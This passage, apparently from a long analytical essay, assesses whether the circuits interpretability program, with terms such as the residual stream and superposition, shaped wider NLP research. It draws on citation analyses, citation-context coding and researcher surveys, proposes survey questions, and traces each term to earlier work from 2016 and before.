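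They then trained a classifier on 12 kinds of evidence. The most useful was how many times the citing paper mentions the work in each section, since a mention under "methods" is a stronger sign of importance than a mention under "related work". Other clues included a shared author, an appearance in a table, and phrases like "we follow". When the classifier was set to catch 90 per cent of the important citations, about 65 per cent of the citations it flagged were important. In 1,000 typical citations, about 146 would be important. The classifier would catch 131 of them and wrongly flag about 71 others.

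These clues detect the influence of methods better than the influence of ideas. A team that reuses an algorithm will probably mention it in several sections and compare against it in a table, but a team that based its design on the idea of a shared stream might cite the source only once, in the introduction. The classifier would probably label that citation incidental. The shared-author clue also gives more weight to follow-up work by the original group, which is less relevant to a question about outsiders.

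Two of the researchers coded each paper's themes from its title and abstract. They covered the 50 most cited IA papers, the 50 most cited non-IA papers, and 456 papers highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited IA papers, for a total of 556, the number in the study's abstract. The total of 585 given elsewhere in the study also includes 29 papers that survey respondents had named more than once as influences.

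Over 33 per cent of the non-IA papers in the highly influenced group proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the complaint that IA work never improves models, and a few good counterexamples are enough to answer it. The percentage is little help in judging how strong the effect is, because new methods are common throughout the field and were also a theme in 32 per cent of the 50 most cited non-IA papers.

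The examples also mix the influence of ideas with the influence of resources. Some new methods for in-context learning cite an analysis of why worked examples in a prompt help a model, and an author could well have changed their mind about how prompts work after reading it. New methods for reducing bias often cite collections of stereotyped sentences, which are resources that researchers use to test models.

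Among the 50 most cited non-IA papers, 22 were highly influenced by some IA work and 28 by none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in the field cites IA findings but is probably not driven by them. This is a natural reading because the list consists largely of popular models, datasets and methods, such as the language model BART and the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. If IA ideas were shaping the field's main products, more of these papers should be highly influenced by IA work.

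The same figure also supports a more favourable reading. The label is demanding, and most citations of any kind don't receive it. Valenzuela and colleagues found that 14.6 per cent of citations were important. If each of the 50 papers cited four IA papers, and each citation had that chance of being important, the chance that a paper had no important IA citation would be 0.854⁴, or about 53 per cent. About 27 of the 50 papers would then have none. The number of IA citations is invented, but the example shows that 28 out of 50 could arise even if authors used IA work as much as any other work they cited. HotpotQA (2018) and BART also came out before the 2021 transformer paper, so they could not have drawn on it.

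The favourable reading explains why the figure is weak evidence against influence, but it is not evidence that the work influenced ideas. Choosing between the two readings would require looking at what the 50 papers say about the IA work they cite.

### What the study can say about circuits research

The 477 IA papers in the citation analysis all appeared at ACL or EMNLP. The circuits program published mainly in Distill and on Anthropic's own website, so the success index and betweenness results describe other people's papers. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work on websites and at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. They mention the residual stream as an example of a new metaphor for understanding models but give no separate citation figures for it.

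The conference papers end in 2023. *Toy Models of Superposition* had been out for little more than a year by then, and the first of the two papers on monosemanticity came out that October. That left researchers hardly any time to absorb either paper, write their own and get it through review.

The study also did not analyse what authors wrote around their citations. It used Semantic Scholar's automatic labels for citation intent, which showed that authors cited influential IA papers mostly as background, less often for methods and least often to compare results. They cited the top non-IA papers mostly for methods. A background citation might acknowledge an idea that changed the author's approach, or it might be there because everybody cites the paper.

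*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Mosbach co-wrote, states the 2024 result more boldly. It calls the impact of interpretability papers "predominantly conceptual" because most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The 2024 data do not support that conclusion, because citations that credit no practical change may reflect a change in thinking or only courtesy.

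No one seems to have replicated the study. The closest later work is *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025), which tracked mentions of 21,104 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers in academic papers, patents, the media and policy documents. For each topic, Zhang divided the average number of mentions per paper by the average for all papers. The topic "interpretability and analysis" scored above average in the media and in policy documents. Only language modelling was above average in all four areas, so interpretability must have been at or below average in academic citations, patents or both. Attention from journalists and officials is a kind of impact, but it is not evidence that researchers think differently.

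### Reading the sentences around a citation

Citation-context analysis tries to find out what authors use a work for. The analyst first extracts every sentence that cites the work, along with some of the surrounding text. In *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted the citing sentence, one sentence on either side and the section heading. They found that PDF-conversion software sometimes reordered the references or confused digits, which can attach a sentence to the wrong paper without warning, so they reprocessed the affected papers with a second program. For a single cited work, a person could check each match by hand.

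The next step is to sort the contexts by function. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) uses three categories that Semantic Scholar later adopted. A background citation gives information about a problem or concept, a method citation marks the use of a method, tool or dataset, and a result comparison compares the paper's findings with someone else's. The paper's dataset, SciCite, has 11,020 contexts from computer science and medicine, of which 58 per cent are background, 29 per cent method and 13 per cent comparison.

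Crowd workers coded most of SciCite. They had to get at least 75 per cent of the test questions right, and the team discarded contexts on which the workers disagreed too much. An expert recoded 100 contexts and agreed with the crowd on 86 per cent of them.

This scheme is reliable partly because it is coarse. ACL-ARC, an older collection of 1,941 citations in computational linguistics, has separate categories for work that motivated a paper (5 per cent) and work that it extends (4 per cent). Cohan and colleagues merged both into background because they considered them too rare to be useful. But these two categories matter most in a study of conceptual influence, and the merged category doesn't separate them from polite acknowledgements.

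After coding, the analyst has to check whether different people reach the same answers. Simple percentages look too good when one category is rare. Suppose two coders read 400 contexts, each marks 20 as showing the use of an idea, and they agree on only 10 of those. They still agree on 380 of the 400 contexts, or 95 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Valenzuela and colleagues' study, two experts judging whether citations were important agreed on 93.9 per cent of a subset. If each called 14.6 per cent important, κ is about 0.76.

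Other coders have found citations harder to classify. Ratul and colleagues asked six machine learning researchers to judge 510 citations. The researchers' agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was only 0.46 on whether the cited work was an experimental baseline, a source of data or a direct foundation of the paper, and 0.49 on how central the work was, from 1 to 5. These are fairly concrete questions, and people would probably agree less about whether an idea had shaped someone's reasoning.

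Once people can agree on the intent of citations, a program can learn to label it. Cohan and colleagues trained a model to predict citation intent, with additional training on predicting which section a citation came from and whether a sentence needed one. It achieved an F1 score of 67.9 out of 100 on ACL-ARC. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open language models. The best, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, reached about 80 on SciCite with a few examples in the prompt and 86.8 after further training. On ACL-ARC, which has six categories, it reached only 68.5 after further training. Older specialised systems had scored higher, with 89.5 on SciCite and 76.5 on ACL-ARC.

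Those models were small. Stronger ones are now available, but they would not remove the disagreement between human coders. Ratul and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, matched the human label for baselines and foundations 81.6 per cent of the time. About one in four citations in their data has that label, so always answering no would score about 75 per cent. On centrality, the model's kappa with the human labels was 0.355. They accept this level of agreement because the model disagreed with people no more than some of the people disagreed with one another. That may be good enough for a recommendation tool, but it's a poor basis for measuring a category that makes up 5 per cent of citations.

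### Coding citations of the 2021 transformer paper

A study of the circuits program could start with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which gave the term "residual stream" its current meaning for many readers. Coders would first set aside citing papers whose main contribution is interpretability, then sort the citation contexts in the remaining papers using categories that distinguish words, results and ideas. The examples in this table are invented.

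| Code | What the citing authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Identify a field or topic | "Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal workings of networks." |
| Term | Borrow a name | "We add noise to the residual stream during training." |
| Result | Rely on a finding | "Induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers." |
| Method | Apply a procedure | "We split the final vector into one contribution per layer." |
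| Idea | Reason from the paper's picture of a model | "All layers share one channel with limited room, so our memory module gets a separate one." |
| Dispute | Reject or qualify a claim | "We find little sign that later layers clear what earlier ones wrote." |

Term and Idea are the hardest categories to tell apart. One test is whether the citing team would still have a reason for what it did without the 2021 paper's picture of layers that communicate through a shared channel. The team that added noise to the residual stream could have added the same noise to the "hidden state", so its citation belongs under Term. Idea fits the team that built a separate channel, because its argument for doing so depended on that picture.

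Real citations can be harder to classify. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites the 2021 paper with three other works to introduce mechanistic interpretability, which is a clear Pointer. Mosbach and colleagues cite it when they describe reading from and writing to the residual stream as a new metaphor. They discuss the idea but don't use it to reach a conclusion about a model, so Pointer is probably the best code for this citation too. The main count would exclude their paper anyway, because it analyses a field's interpretability research. Coders would need a written rule for cases like this before they start.

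Each record should also include the date, the section and any other works cited in the same sentence. If authors regularly credit both the 2021 paper and an earlier one for the residual stream, that is evidence about who introduced the idea to them. Recording shared authors would help separate outside influence from the circuits group's own follow-up work.

The Idea category will probably be small. If 20 of 400 contexts belong to it, the estimate is 5 per cent, and the true share could plausibly be between about 3 and 7 per cent. Two people should read all 400, because with so few cases, a few disagreements would change the result. Coding the citations of a comparable paper from outside interpretability would also help show whether 5 per cent is high or low for a paper of this kind.

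### Where citation contexts mislead

Language models now help to write papers and choose references, which is a growing problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 and asked six models to fill the gaps. Of the human citations, 21 per cent supported the cited work, 19 per cent contrasted with it and 60 per cent just mentioned it. Another model assigned these labels and agreed reasonably well with human annotators (kappa 0.60).

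Only 11 to 17 per cent of the models' sentences drew a contrast. Where a human had drawn one, the models wrote a supporting sentence in 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of cases. They also chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose, and tended to pick older papers.

The experiment does not show how often such sentences are published. But a well-known paper from 2021 is the sort of work that models would tend to add, and it could gain citations from authors who have never opened it. Most of these would probably be Pointers, so a rise in total citations without a rise in the Idea category would be a warning sign.

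Authors may also cite a work without describing its influence on them. Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, asked corresponding authors which works had shaped or inspired their published papers, and received answers about 2,295 papers. They then used a classifier to look for citing sentences that described building on a work's ideas, framing or methods. Of the named works for which citing text was available, only 7.6 per cent had such a sentence.

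Some of this gap may come from the method. Respondents could have been too generous when ticking items from a shortlist of up to eight of their own references, and the classifier makes mistakes. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that authors often don't say how a cited work affected them. Finding many citations of the 2021 paper under Idea would therefore be strong evidence of conceptual influence, while finding few would be much weaker evidence that the influence was absent.

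## The case for asking researchers

Some changes in how people think never appear in print. Suppose an engineer plans to add a memory module to a transformer, remembers that all the layers already share one residual stream with limited room, and drops the plan. When the team writes a paper about the model they built, they have no reason to mention a module that nobody added. Only the engineer can report that the idea changed the design, because neither term counts nor citations would show it.

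Pandey and colleagues found that authors often don't say what a cited work contributed, even when it shaped their paper. Some people who design models at AI companies rarely publish. A survey can reach them and include questions about where respondents learned an idea and what they would have done without it.

### What 138 researchers reported

Alongside their citation analysis, Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey from 19 March to 7 June 2024. They tested a draft on four senior researchers, then advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. They received 138 responses, 61 per cent of them from people who did not work on interpretability and analysis (IA).

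Among respondents outside IA, 65 per cent said IA had changed their mental model of what language models can and cannot do, compared with 77 per cent of IA researchers. Sixty per cent of those outside IA took research ideas from it, compared with 91 per cent of IA researchers, and 59 per cent used it to help explain their own results, compared with 64 per cent. A changed mental model was the most common of these three effects outside IA, and the gap between the two groups was only 12 points for this effect but 31 for research ideas. Only 9 of the 138 respondents said that IA did not influence their work at all.

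This is the most direct evidence so far that interpretability research changes how outsiders think. But the option about mental models referred to "capabilities and limitations", so a respondent could tick it after reading that models handle negation badly. That respondent would have learned a new fact about models without adopting a new concept, so the 65 per cent figure probably overstates conceptual influence.

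Respondents also reported how often they used concepts from IA research in their day-to-day work. The median answer was "sometimes" outside IA and "often" within it. The question listed five examples: probing, the residual stream, induction heads, causal interventions (changing something inside a model to see what happens) and the idea that MLP layers act as memories. Only the residual stream and induction heads are distinctive circuits terms. Someone who trained probes every week but had never heard of a residual stream could truthfully have answered "always", so the result can't be credited to circuits research.

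Mosbach and colleagues also asked respondents to name up to five interpretability and analysis (IA) papers that had influenced their work, which comes a little closer to measuring the influence of circuits research. Respondents named 29 papers more than once. Five of these had mechanistic interpretability as a theme, compared with ten for the analysis of representations and seven for probing. Even five may overstate the influence of circuits research, because mechanistic interpretability is broader than the circuits program and IA researchers chose some of the papers.

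Opinions also varied by area. Among respondents, 72 per cent rated IA research "very important" for work on bias, and 63 per cent did so for work on reasoning and factuality. The worst result of the five areas was for engineering large language models, where 31 per cent thought it was not important. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that circuits ideas affect design, because an earlier question had described this kind of engineering as distributed training, hardware and unstable optimisation. The residual stream is more relevant to designing a new architecture, which no question covered separately.

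### Whether progress would have been slower

Mosbach and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the last five years' progress in language processing would have been impossible without findings from interpretability and analysis (IA) research, and whether it would have been slower. Most agreed that it would have been slower, but not that it would have been impossible.

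"Slower" is a low bar, because removing almost any useful work would slow a field down a little. The scale also measured how strongly people agreed, not how much time they thought the field would have lost. One respondent complained that the survey asked about usefulness in absolute terms, when the same effort might have achieved more elsewhere.

Surprisingly, people closest to interpretability and analysis research rated its effect on progress lower than others did. This was true of those who worked on it, those who read more of it than other topics, and those who used its concepts often or always. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that people who know the field well may judge it more accurately, or that the two groups may have different papers in mind, since insiders read a lot of average work while outsiders mostly see the few papers that become famous.

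If insiders are better judges, outsiders probably overstate the field's influence. If outsiders are thinking of the famous papers, their answers are more useful for assessing circuits research, because ideas that spread beyond a field usually do so through its best-known work. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the suspicion that the favourable results come from interpretability researchers praising their own field.

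### Who answered

Nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it. People could see from the title that it was about the impact of interpretability research, so those who found the subject dull had little reason to spend 12 minutes on it, although the introduction encouraged them to take part. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

Differences in willingness to respond could change the survey result substantially. If people outside IA were twice as likely to respond when IA had changed their mental model, the true share behind the reported 65 per cent would be about 48 per cent. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 32 per cent. The sample also included only about 84 people outside IA, and even a random sample of that size could be off by 10 points in either direction.

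Doctoral students made up 41.3 per cent of the sample, which included 27 industry researchers, 5 full professors and one practitioner who was not a researcher. Students learned the field recently, when some of this vocabulary was already in use, and they may not know the earlier terms. They are also less likely than senior researchers to decide how a large model is built.

The line between insiders and outsiders is also unclear. The 39 per cent counted as working on IA match the 54 people who ticked "Science of LMs", an option that also covered scaling laws and learning theory. Someone who studied only scaling laws would therefore have counted as an insider.

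### Can authors tell what influenced them?

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test of self-reports in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors with papers published in 2015 and asked each about two works their paper cited. They received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references, in 15 fields from oncology to linguistics.

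The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. Respondents chose from five answers, each described in concrete terms. A "major" influence affected a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method, while a "minor" one might have added a sentence or two to the discussion. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the lowest answer was that the paper would have been very similar without the reference.

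After removing self-citations, the team found that 53.6 per cent of references had at most a minor influence and 17.6 per cent had a major or very major one. It is somewhat reassuring about self-reports that authors were willing to admit that most of the works they cited had little influence on them. The 17.6 per cent is also close to the 14.6 per cent of citations that Valenzuela and colleagues' expert judged important from the text, although the fields differ and the two methods might not identify the same citations.

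The estimated chance that a work had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2 per cent for a work with one citation to 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. Anyone surveying authors who cite the 2021 transformer paper should therefore compare the results with those for other well-known papers, since an average paper would be too easy a comparison.

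Respondents may have exaggerated the influence of prestigious works because learning from them looks better. To check, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15 per cent of respondents how often other papers had cited each reference. Seeing these counts lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 99 for references in the bottom half of their field. It had almost no effect on reported influence. The change for less-cited references was −0.006 on the five-point scale, with a margin of about 0.11 either way (supplementary information).

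The experiment makes one kind of bias less likely, but it can't show whether authors remember correctly. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be bad at reporting their own mental processes. An engineer who first heard "residual stream" from a colleague and read the 2021 paper a year later might sincerely name the paper as the source.

The study also has two gaps that matter for circuits research. Its 15 fields did not include computer science, and it only covered works that authors had already cited. It could therefore identify citations that did not reflect influence, but it could not detect the influence of uncited work. To find that influence, a survey has to ask researchers about the idea itself instead of the works in their reference lists.

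### Surveys of people who use and build models

More recent surveys mostly ask what people use. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used methods for explaining a model after training. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, was by far the most popular method, used by 70.6 per cent. Only four people (11.8 per cent) had used mechanistic interpretability, while 29.4 per cent had used concept-based explanations, a category in which Moshkovitz and colleagues include sparse autoencoders.

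Four out of 34 is too few to say much about practice in general, especially because about 70 per cent of the group were academics. The question was also about tools, and a person who chose feature attribution because it was easy to run might still picture the model as layers writing to a shared stream.

Studies of industry have a similar focus. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, describes growing use of interpretability toolkits and of SHAP and LIME, two attribution methods that work without looking inside the model. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, an annual survey of AI engineers run by the investor Yaron (2026), received 1,048 responses and concentrates on what people build and operate. No published survey of model developers seems to have tested whether they know or use circuits concepts. But judging by Yaron's response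 count, a few questions added to an existing survey could reach far more practitioners than Mosbach and colleagues did.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey on AI safety, comes closer in method. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

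That result looks less like a failure to spread when compared with the results for ordinary machine learning terms. For "Markov random fields", a standard topic in statistics courses, the figure was 41 per cent. Without such comparisons, it would be hard to tell whether "residual stream" was obscure or about as familiar as other technical terms.

Field's survey also shows how easy it is to misreport results from a familiarity scale. The abstract says that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 per cent is the share who said they knew it fairly well or well. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and the survey did not check whether they knew the terms.

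### Four questions about circuits concepts

A survey about the circuits program could borrow the best parts of these designs. The following four questions would distinguish between recognising a term, understanding it and using it.

1. How well do you know each of these terms, as people use them about neural networks: residual stream, superposition, induction head, polysemantic neuron, dropout, Markov random field, ballast neuron?
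2. In your own words, what does "superposition" mean when people use it about neural networks? (On the next screen, with no way back:) Where did you first come across the idea, and in roughly what year?
3. Think of the last model or method you worked on. Did any of the ideas above lead to a decision that you would not have made otherwise? Please describe it, and include anything you decided not to do.
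4. If you had never come across the phrase "residual stream", what would you call that part of a transformer, and would anything about it be harder to think about?

"Ballast neuron" is an invented term, so anyone who claims to know it is mistaken or bluffing. The analyst should first search the literature to make sure that nobody has started using it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20 per cent of people who cite a paper have read the original, and they suggested a similar test of honesty, which was to ask scientists whether they read all the papers they cite. An invented term is a better test, because a few scientists may really read everything they cite.

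The false claims also allow a rough correction. If a share q of respondents say they know a real term, and a share f say they know the invented one, the corrected share is:

(q − f) / (1 − f)

The correction uses the earlier formula for an imperfect classifier and assumes that everyone who knows the real term says so. If 60 per cent claim to know "residual stream" and 12 per cent claim to know the invented term "ballast neuron", the corrected share is 0.48 / 0.88, or about 55 per cent. This may still be too high, because engineers have talked about "residual connections" for years, so "residual stream" probably sounds more familiar than an invented term to people who have never seen it.

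In the second question, respondents have to explain superposition before they see the list of possible sources, because the list would give hints. Two people who don't know the respondents' jobs should grade the answers. A good answer would mention overlapping directions or more features than dimensions. "One neuron responds to several things" describes polysemanticity and should get its own code. Answers about quantum states should also get their own code. The year respondents give helps to catch faulty memories. Someone who names *Toy Models of Superposition* as the source but gives the year 2020 must be wrong about one of them, because the paper came out in 2022.

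Respondents can now ask a chatbot for a definition in seconds. Timing the answers would catch some of this, but it would be safer to ask a random subset the same question in a short live interview and compare the results.

The third question comes closest to measuring conceptual influence. It follows Orgad and colleagues, who define an action as a decision that people would not have made without an insight from interpretability. Asking respondents for a description makes it harder for them to agree out of politeness, and the last part of the question is meant to find cases like the abandoned memory module. Respondents could then rate the idea's influence on the five-point scale that Teplitskiy and colleagues used, so that the answers are comparable with theirs.

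The fourth question tests whether the phrase is useful to researchers beyond being a label. If most respondents say they would write "hidden state" instead and lose nothing, the circuits program has mainly supplied a name. The answers will be guesses, because respondents have to imagine never having learned the phrase, but people are likely to guess better about their own work than about five years of progress in a whole field.

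The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. The analyst could randomly sample researchers who have written non-interpretability papers about transformers and invite them to a survey about "how researchers describe neural networks", without mentioning interpretability. About 15 per cent of the people Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed completed their survey. At that rate, 400 complete responses would take about 2,700 invitations, or 4,000 at Field's rate of 10 per cent. Engineers who don't publish would need a separate sample, recruited through their employers or an existing industry survey, and the analyst should report their answers separately.

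## The case that the credit belongs to earlier work

Critics of the circuits program say that several of its best-known terms are new names for things other researchers had already described. If they are right, counting uses of those terms would give the program credit for other people's ideas. Similarly, a survey finding that most engineers learned "residual stream" from the 2021 transformer paper would show where they picked up the phrase, but not who came up with it. The critics' argument is stronger for some terms than for others.

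### "Residual stream" in 2016

The phrase "residual stream" appeared in print more than five years before the 2021 paper. *Resnet in Resnet* (Targ, Almeida and Lyman, 2016) described an image classifier with two parallel channels, a "residual stream" and a "transient stream". The design extended the residual network, or ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

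Targ and colleagues worried that this adding makes features from early layers pile up even when later layers no longer need them, and that a layer has difficulty learning the weights that would remove them. The transient stream has no shortcut, so the network can use it to discard information. Elhage and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021 about the residual stream's limited room. The 2016 paper therefore contained part of the idea as well as the phrase.

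However, its stream works differently. If A and B stand for learned operations, r for the residual stream and t for the transient stream, the update is:

r_(l+1) = σ(A r_l + B t_l + r_l)

The function σ rescales the numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Because it applies to the whole sum, each layer alters everything already in the stream, and the final vector is not the sum of the layers' contributions.

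Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016), in *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes*, came closer eight months later. Their network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. Such networks usually shrink the image in steps, called pooling, which helps them recognise objects but blurs the objects' edges. Pohlen and colleagues therefore ran two streams side by side. The "pooling stream" shrinks the image and enlarges it again, while the "residual stream" stays at full resolution:

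z_n = z_(n−1) + H(y_(n−1), z_(n−1))

Here z is the residual stream, y is the pooling stream and H is what each unit adds. Apart from y, this is the transformer's update rule. Pohlen and colleagues also wrote out the main consequence, that the stream at any point equals an earlier state plus everything added since. They credited the inventors of ResNets with showing this for ordinary residual networks.

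The mathematics is very close to the transformer version, but the stream has a different role. Pohlen and colleagues' network has two routes for information, and the word "residual" distinguishes one from the other. In a transformer, all the layers communicate through the residual stream. Pohlen and colleagues used the sum to explain why their network is easy to train, since the error signal can pass straight back to early layers, while Elhage and colleagues used it to trace how layers affect one another.

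For example, if an early neuron writes to the stream along (0, 3) and a much later one reads along (0, 1), their product, 3, acts like a single weight connecting them directly. Elhage and colleagues called these products "virtual weights". The calculation works because layers read from and write to the stream by linear operations, a property they considered very unusual among neural networks. In their note on the history of the design, they credit ResNets and two older designs, highway networks and LSTMs, but neither of the 2016 papers.

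People now also dispute the emphasis on linearity. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* accepts that the updates are additive and that this is interesting, but argues that the stream is not linear with respect to anything that would help researchers much. If that is right, less of the 2021 paper's contribution remains than the popularity of the phrase "residual stream" suggests, because the additive part was already in print in 2016. The note still uses that phrase, which comes from the 2021 paper.

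### Superposition before the toy models

Anthropic's own researchers have documented much of the earlier history of superposition. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a word like "tie" has several senses but usually only one embedding. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues (2016) argued that the senses lie in "linear superposition" within that embedding. They recovered the senses with sparse coding, which represents each embedding as a sum of a few items from a long list.

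*Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) restates their model in a form that is easy to compare with the circuits version:

v ≈ c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_k a_k

The embedding v has d dimensions, the a's are k directions that all words share, and only a few of the c's are nonzero. One direction might represent clothing, and both "tie" and "bow" would use it. In the model, k is larger than d, so some of the directions must overlap. This is superposition as the circuits program later defined it, with components of word meaning in place of features. The main difference is that Arora and colleagues were explaining word embeddings, while the circuits program applied the idea to any layer of a network.

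Other fields had worked on the same problem for longer. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. Templeton and colleagues say superposition is arguably just this idea, along with a related one about overlapping directions, taken seriously for neural networks. They trace sparse autoencoders to a 1996 paper on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field. In that work, the neurons were the sparse parts that explained an image, whereas a sparse autoencoder treats the neurons as the data and looks for sparse parts that explain them.

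The link to "distributed representation", a much older term in neuroscience and machine learning, is looser. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses an example from Thorpe (1989) to show that the term has two meanings. Suppose neurons that are either on or off have to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A purely local code uses 16 neurons, one for each object. One kind of distributed code represents each object as a combination of independent features, with one neuron for each of the four shapes and four colours. Another kind treats each object as a feature of its own and gives it a unique on-off pattern across only four neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. Only the second kind has more features than neurons, as superposition requires, so a writer who used "distributed representation" in the first sense had not anticipated superposition.

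### Polysemantic neurons and entanglement

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several types of feature. The two terms differ slightly, because the facets of a multifaceted neuron may be related, but the 2016 paper's supplement shows a neuron whose features are unrelated. A year later, Olah and two colleagues published an image of a neuron that responded to animal faces and car bodies. Olah went on to lead the circuits work, so he contributed to both it and the research that preceded it.

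In 1981, Hinton discussed neurons that respond to multiple features. Neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity and have studied it closely since developing the necessary tools in the last decade or two. Several groups therefore knew about the phenomenon before *Zoom In* called such neurons "polysemantic" in 2020.

Casper (2023) makes the renaming argument most fully, in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. He argues that AI safety researchers read too little outside their own circle and so rename or repeat existing work. He had co-written a 2022 survey of interpretability methods with Räuker and others. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew significantly on work by AI safety researchers.

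His main example is that most deep learning researchers already called polysemanticity and superposition "entanglement". Bengio and colleagues used the word in 2012 for representations that mix up different factors, such as the lighting and the angle of a photograph. A large literature on "disentanglement" followed. Casper says that the 2017 and 2020 articles by Olah's group barely engaged with it, although he found the discussion of related work in *Toy Models* much more thorough. He also points out that Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016. He concludes that two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and that this may have isolated a generation of researchers from earlier work.

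Casper's case is stronger for polysemanticity than for superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the features are entangled. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. But if the layer holds three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give each its own neuron. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that disentanglement research generally assumes no more features than dimensions, whereas superposition involves more. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition might be one reason disentanglement is difficult.

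The two vocabularies have since merged. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe "feature disentanglement" as the remedy for polysemanticity, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines disentanglement as turning polysemantic signals into monosemantic ones. The older word is now used for the goal, with the circuits terms describing the states before and after. In sentences like these, "entangled" could often replace "polysemantic" with little loss of meaning.

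### Two communities and the word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar point about the field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", which they find researchers use in four ways. The narrow technical sense is explaining a network through its internal causes, which requires changing something and observing the effect. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes from the community that grew up around circuits work and AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

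A paper can be mechanistic in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose linguists in 2018 trained a probe to find out whether a network's activations encode grammatical number. They looked inside the model but changed nothing in it, and they had no connection to the circuits community. Their paper would be mechanistic in both broad senses but in neither narrow one.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this confusion was a historical accident. Olah introduced the term in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned images and the dominant method was to highlight the pixels that affected an output. He wanted to distinguish circuits, a new approach in computer vision, from that method. But in 2021 the work moved to language models, where researchers had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since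 2018. The newcomers' goals and methods continued what this community was already doing.

For a while the two groups had little contact. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many in the older group did not know this community existed. Some newcomers argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Popular tutorials began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so a student could learn the field without hearing about earlier work.

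When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, researchers from the older group complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper on controlling models through their representations ignored a lot of work from the previous five years. Yoav Artzi said a supposedly new ability was probably not new, and Tim Davidson said mechanistic researchers were rediscovering known facts about the shapes that data can form.

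These complaints are good evidence of poor reading habits but weaker evidence against the circuits program. Belinkov was criticising a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, who were not part of that program. Andreas was talking about probing, which the circuits program did not claim to have invented. None of the four complaints was about the residual stream or superposition.

Despite the friction, many in the older group adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons. Charities in the effective altruism movement had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Alexander Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people about to start a doctorate were most excited about the subject, so advisers had a reason to offer it. Student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. Using the label also showed that a researcher was taking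 part in the new conversation.

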